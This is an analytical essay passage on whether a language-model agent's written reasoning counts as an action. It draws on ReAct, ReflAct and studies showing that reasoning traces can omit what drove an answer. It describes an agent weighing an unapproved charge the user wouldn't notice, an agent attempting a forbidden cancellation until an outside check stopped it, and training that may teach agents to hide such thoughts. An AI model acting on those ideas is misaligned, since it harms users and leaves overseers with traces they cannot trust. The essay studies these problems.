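Metareasoning treats computations as options an agent can choose, and many designers of language-model agents treat written thoughts the same way. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding everything a language model can write to the agent's list of actions.

In the usual set-up, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action from a set A, which contains the commands its environment accepts, such as "open fridge 1". ReAct enlarges this set to

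Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. An action chosen from L is called a thought. It doesn't affect the environment, so it brings back no observation. It changes only the context, which is the text the model reads before it chooses again:

next context = (current context, thought)

Unlike a thought, a command also adds whatever the environment returns to the context. Yao and colleagues mostly used the method without training the model. They showed PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, a few worked examples in which people had typed their thoughts between commands, and the model continued in the same format.

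### Cleaning a knife

One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. Its first thought is a plan to find a knife, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop. In its second thought, it lists the places where a knife might be and decides to start with cabinet 1. It then visits six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, and sees a knife on the second countertop.

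The agent writes that it has found a knife and should take it, then takes it. It writes that it should go to the sink next, goes there and cleans the knife. After writing a last thought about where the knife belongs, it goes to the first countertop and puts the knife down.

The agent issued 16 commands and wrote five thoughts, so it performed 21 actions by ReAct's count and 16 by the boundary-based count. In a real kitchen, the effects-based list might include only taking the knife, cleaning it and putting it down. The game responded to each command with a description, such as what was in a cabinet, and to each thought with only "OK.", which gave the agent no new information.

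The same model, given the same examples with the thoughts removed, also found the knife. But it tried to clean the knife at a countertop, and nothing happened. It then repeated the same round of commands without going to the sink. Yao and colleagues believe a thought identifying the sink as the next stop would have prevented this.

In another test, the agent's thoughts could only restate its goals. It wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", then picked up the unwashed one and put it on the countertop as if it were clean, so a bad thought can evidently hurt the agent's performance as much as a missing one.

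The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 per cent of 134 household games, compared with 45 per cent for the best prompt without thoughts. On 500 online shopping tasks, the success rates were 40.0 and 30.1 per cent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model answered 27.4 per cent correctly with ReAct and 29.4 per cent when it reasoned without looking anything up. Current models are far stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

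*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain the method's performance, and attributes it instead to the close similarity between the worked examples and the new tasks. It reports that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could disrupt the method. Similarity alone doesn't easily explain why the two agents in the original experiment performed differently, since both saw the same examples, but the thoughts in those examples may also have closely matched what the new tasks required.

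### Where later designs put the thoughts

In *ReSpAct*, Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024) let some of the actions in L address the user. The user's reply becomes an observation, just as the contents of a cabinet would. In one household example, the agent needs a tomato. It first writes a thought that tomatoes are likely to be in the fridge, on a countertop or in a cabinet, and gets the response "OK." It then tells the user almost the same thing and asks where to look. The user replies that they threw one into the garbage can earlier.

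The sentence was internal the first time and an action under all three definitions the second time. The difference was where it went, so being made of language doesn't settle whether thoughts are actions. Being able to speak also helped the agent, which outperformed ReAct by 6 percentage points on household tasks and 4 on shopping.

In *Agent Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide what their system does into reasoning and action, by which they mean using a tool to interact with the environment. But when they describe the system mathematically, its actions are "the generation of the next token", which makes every fragment of reasoning an action too. The narrower meaning describes what the system does in the world, while the broader one suits reinforcement learning, because a language model chooses a token at each step.

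*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* puts reasoning in a separate space, Z, whose steps by definition do not change the state of the environment. The paper still calls these steps "internal reasoning actions" and allows a trainer to reward useful ones and penalise repetitive ones. A single language model can produce both the reasoning and the external actions, with the surrounding software keeping them apart. The framework's safety constraints apply only to external actions, so an agent with read-only access could reason about deleting a database, within its token budget, but could not issue the command.

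*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls everything an agent does an action, and divides actions into internal and external. Internal actions, such as reasoning and retrieving a memory, work on what the agent has stored. External actions include controlling a robot, talking to a person and navigating a website.

### A list of choices

These designs differ mostly in what they put on the list from which a model chooses, rather than in what they take an action to be. For example, Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, describe thinking as actions that neither earn reward nor change the environment, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. They prove that an agent with the best possible policy never thinks.

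The proof relies on discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, an agent that thinks twice before acting gets 81 per cent (0.9²) of what it would have got by taking the same action immediately. An agent that already knew the right move in every situation would therefore skip the thoughts.

Thinking is worthwhile only while the agent's first inclination is worse than what it would do after thinking. In one example, an agent on a line of ten squares has two "thought states", one in which it walks away from the goal and one in which it walks towards it. Early in training, it learns to switch to the better thought state before moving. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk straight to the goal without switching.

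Hanna and Corrado have to assume that no reward is negative, because an agent that faced only penalties could postpone them forever by thinking. They also assume that the world does not change while the agent thinks, which they accept is wrong for tasks like driving. These simplifications are sensible for studying how agents learn, but they would be strange premises for a theory of what an agent does.

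ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, later called thinking "a strange kind of action" in the essay *The Second Half*, because it doesn't directly affect the external world. I think it seems much less strange if A ∪ L is read as a list of choices. The list then wouldn't settle whether thoughts are actions, just as a chess program's list of positions to examine doesn't settle whether examining one is a move.

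### Swapping the thought

A designer still needs a reason to put thoughts on the list, and the usual one is that they change what the agent does next. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *ReflAct*. In an ALFWorld task that required an agent to heat an apple and put it in a garbage can, they stopped the agent just after it had opened the microwave. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to its next command after no thought and after each of three different thoughts.

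With no thought, heating the apple was the most likely command, but putting something down or going elsewhere still had a real chance. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable commands. Two thoughts containing false or conflicting information made unsuitable commands more likely. The task, the kitchen and the history were the same each time, so the differences came from the thought.

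They also measured how undecided the agent was, using the entropy of its next command:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of command a. H is zero if the agent is certain to choose one command, and it rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Averaged over 134 tasks, it was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural ones, the first figure corresponds to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely commands, and the second to hardly having a choice.

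An agent that is more decided can still be wrong. Writing thoughts raised GPT-4o's success rate from 76.1 to 85.1 per cent, but it also made the model fail some tasks that it completed without them. In one failure, an agent looking for a bar of soap put a soap bottle back in a cabinet, wrote a thought about where to look next, and because of it went back to the same cabinet to look for the soap. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to write about its current state in relation to the goal, not just its next move, it succeeded in 93.3 per cent of tasks.

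### Reasoning about values

Thoughts can also change a response in a direction the designers didn't want. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) gave models 4,941 situations in which somebody asks for advice. For each situation, a model rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of explicit reasoning. Another model judged which values each reply supported.

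They scored the gap between the ratings and the reply as

D = (1/2K) · Σ |vₖ − aₖ|

where K is 10, vₖ is the model's rating for value k, and aₖ is the stance its reply takes on that value. Both can be −1, 0 or 1, so D runs from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, the average was 0.1685 without reasoning and 0.1785 with it.

Explicit reasoning therefore slightly widened the gap. Multiplied back by 20, the disagreement was 3.57 steps per situation with reasoning and 3.37 without, a difference of one step on one value in every five situations. On a related measure of agreement, two smaller open models also did worse with reasoning, while Gemini-3-Flash did better. GPT-4o is an old model and had to be told to reason, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason.

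Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often raised values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply. They call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. Leaving a value out isn't always a fault, since someone advising a friend may think about the friend's salary and sensibly decide not to mention it. But when a value is left out, a reader who saw only the reasoning would predict the wrong advice. Correcting the finished reply brought it closer to the stated values than correcting the reasoning did.

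### Whether a trace shows what drove the answer

*ReflAct* shows that changing a thought can change an action, but the thoughts a model writes may not accurately explain why it acts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates influence from accuracy with a simple diagram. Information can go from the prompt through the reasoning trace to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. Suppose a misleading hint in the prompt leads the model to answer B. If the trace argues for B without mentioning the hint, it omits the cause of the answer.

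*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It also cites findings that this reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Similarly, someone who can multiply 17 by 24 only on paper will leave more informative workings than someone who already knew the answer.

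Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when nine open models settle on an answer across seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they decoded the model's internal state to estimate whether it was already committed to the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, though this varied greatly with the problems. Agreement was 91.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic puzzles, but 4.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

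In 58.0 per cent of the mismatches, the model seemed to have settled already but kept writing as though it were still deliberating. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, the accuracy of the final answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Much of what reads like deliberation therefore comes too late to affect the answer. However, their measure follows a single answer, so it could miss other uses of the text, and they warn against concluding that these steps do nothing.

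This is compatible with the results of swapping thoughts in *ReflAct*. Kim and colleagues intervened when several commands were still possible, whereas Li and colleagues replaced text after the model's choice was apparently settled. Whether a sentence of reasoning matters may depend on its timing as well as its content.

Traces can be poor reports of a model's reasoning partly because of how models are trained. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers and the right format but did not directly consider the content of the reasoning. A trace that helped the model reach the answer could earn the reward even if it made no sense to a reader. The result can be a correct answer with an invalid trace, and the paper concludes that such a trace is not a straightforward guide to how the model reasoned.

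A faithful trace can also be wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and treats validity separately. If the teacher on the bus had written 17 × 4 = 66 and arrived at 406, her working would have been faithful but invalid. A perfect multiplication written out after she had looked up the answer would have been valid but unfaithful.

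### Action, cause and evidence

People arguing about whether a thought is an action often confuse three roles that a reasoning trace can have. Writing the trace may be an action, the trace may cause a later action, and it may be evidence of why the agent acted or of what it would do in other circumstances.

In the dentist example, the agent wrote that the user could not reach the clinic before 17:25. Under the computation-based definition, writing this was an action. It was a cause of the booking if changing 17:25 to 16:45 would have led the agent to choose Monday. It was evidence if a reader could learn from it why the agent had rejected Monday.

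A trace can have any of these roles without the others. The late deliberation that Li and colleagues found counts as a series of actions on ReAct's list, but it causes almost nothing. An encrypted trace like the ones Codex keeps may determine everything the agent does, but a user who can't read it can't use it as evidence. A trace written after the model has settled on its answer may still give the true reason, just as people can correctly explain a decision they made an hour ago.

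ReAct's formula counts thoughts only as actions, but most of the reasons to care about them come from their roles as causes of an agent's behavior and as evidence of those causes. A tester who wants to know why an agent booked the wrong slot needs to find the cause and to know whether the trace is good evidence of it, neither of which depends on whether the thought was an action.

### A harmful step that the agent does not take

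Suppose the flight-booking agent finds that the company's account has expired. It writes that the user's personal card is on file and that the user probably wouldn't notice a charge to it until the end of the month. It then writes that the user hasn't approved the charge, and asks what to do.

The agent asked the user a question and didn't charge the card. The 2021 definition excludes decisions that the agent doesn't carry out, so it also excludes this thought, since the agent decided against the charge. ReAct would list the thought as an action, but that wouldn't make it an offence against the user, who was consulted and lost nothing.

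The thought may have been useful, because the agent could hardly have asked about the card without first noticing it. If trainers penalised the thought as misconduct, the agent might learn to ask less often, or to stop writing such thoughts down while still being influenced by the card.

The trace shows that the agent found a way to pay without permission and considered whether the user would notice. This gives a tester reason to run the case again, perhaps with the sentence about approval deleted, to see whether the agent then uses the card. That would be the same kind of test as swapping thoughts in *ReflAct*, and much more informative than the trace alone. A trace that never mentioned the card would be only weak evidence of safety, since traces often omit what influences a model.

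The booking agent stopped by itself, at least on this run, whereas the airline agent in *LedgerAgent* tried to make a forbidden cancellation and only an outside check stopped it.

### Traces that are shown, saved or passed on

So far the trace has stayed in the agent's context. The table shows how the counts can change when it goes somewhere else.

| What happens to the trace | Computation-based | Boundary-based | Effects-based |
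|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the agent's context | action | no | no |
| The user reads it | action | action | action, if it tells them something that matters |
| The agent saves it to its own memory | action | no | not yet |
| It goes to another company's agent | action | action | action, if somebody gains or loses by it |

If the booking software displays the trace as the model writes it, the user learns that the agent considered their personal card. Showing the trace is then an informative action under the 2021 definition, even though the model may not have written it for the user. If the software shows only a summary, the summary informs them instead.

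People may be able to edit a trace as well as read it. In one failed ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues had a person remove a false sentence from one thought and add hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. Editing two thoughts took much less work than typing dozens of commands, and it worked only because the thoughts affected what the agent did.

In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) keep thoughts in the action set, as in ReAct, and let the agent explore several sequences of thoughts and commands. The agent can undo a step by pasting back the earlier text, as long as the task allows it to return to that point. But when an attempt fails, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong. This reflection stays in its context, so its effects are delayed until later attempts.

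A booking agent with such a memory might save the note "If the company account fails, the personal card works." The note stays inside the agent and affects nobody that day. A month later, the agent reads it and charges the card without asking. The charge is the action that harms the user, and the note contributes to that harm only once the agent relies on it, much as SCHUFA's stored calculation became a decision only once a bank relied on it. An investigator who looked only at the reasoning from the day of the charge might find no more than a reference to an earlier lesson, so the log should link the charge to the note.

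Traces can also go to other agents. In one of Rakshit and colleagues' methods, an auditing agent compares the values expressed in the trace with a target, and a rewriting agent revises the trace before the model writes its reply. If the model and both agents belong to one system, the trace hasn't left that system, and a user who sees only the reply would reasonably treat them as a single agent.

Sending a reasoning trace to an agent that works for somebody else can harm the user. Suppose an assistant negotiating for a hotel room works out that its user would pay up to 200 euros, and its software sends the whole trace to the hotel's agent along with the request. The hotel's agent had been about to offer the room for 150 euros and now asks for 195. The user pays 45 euros more and sees neither the trace nor the lower price. Under the effects-based definition, sending the trace was an action,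 provided that an effect can be "perceivable" without the user noticing it. If the sentence about 200 euros had stayed in the assistant's context, it would only have helped the assistant turn down rooms that cost more than that.
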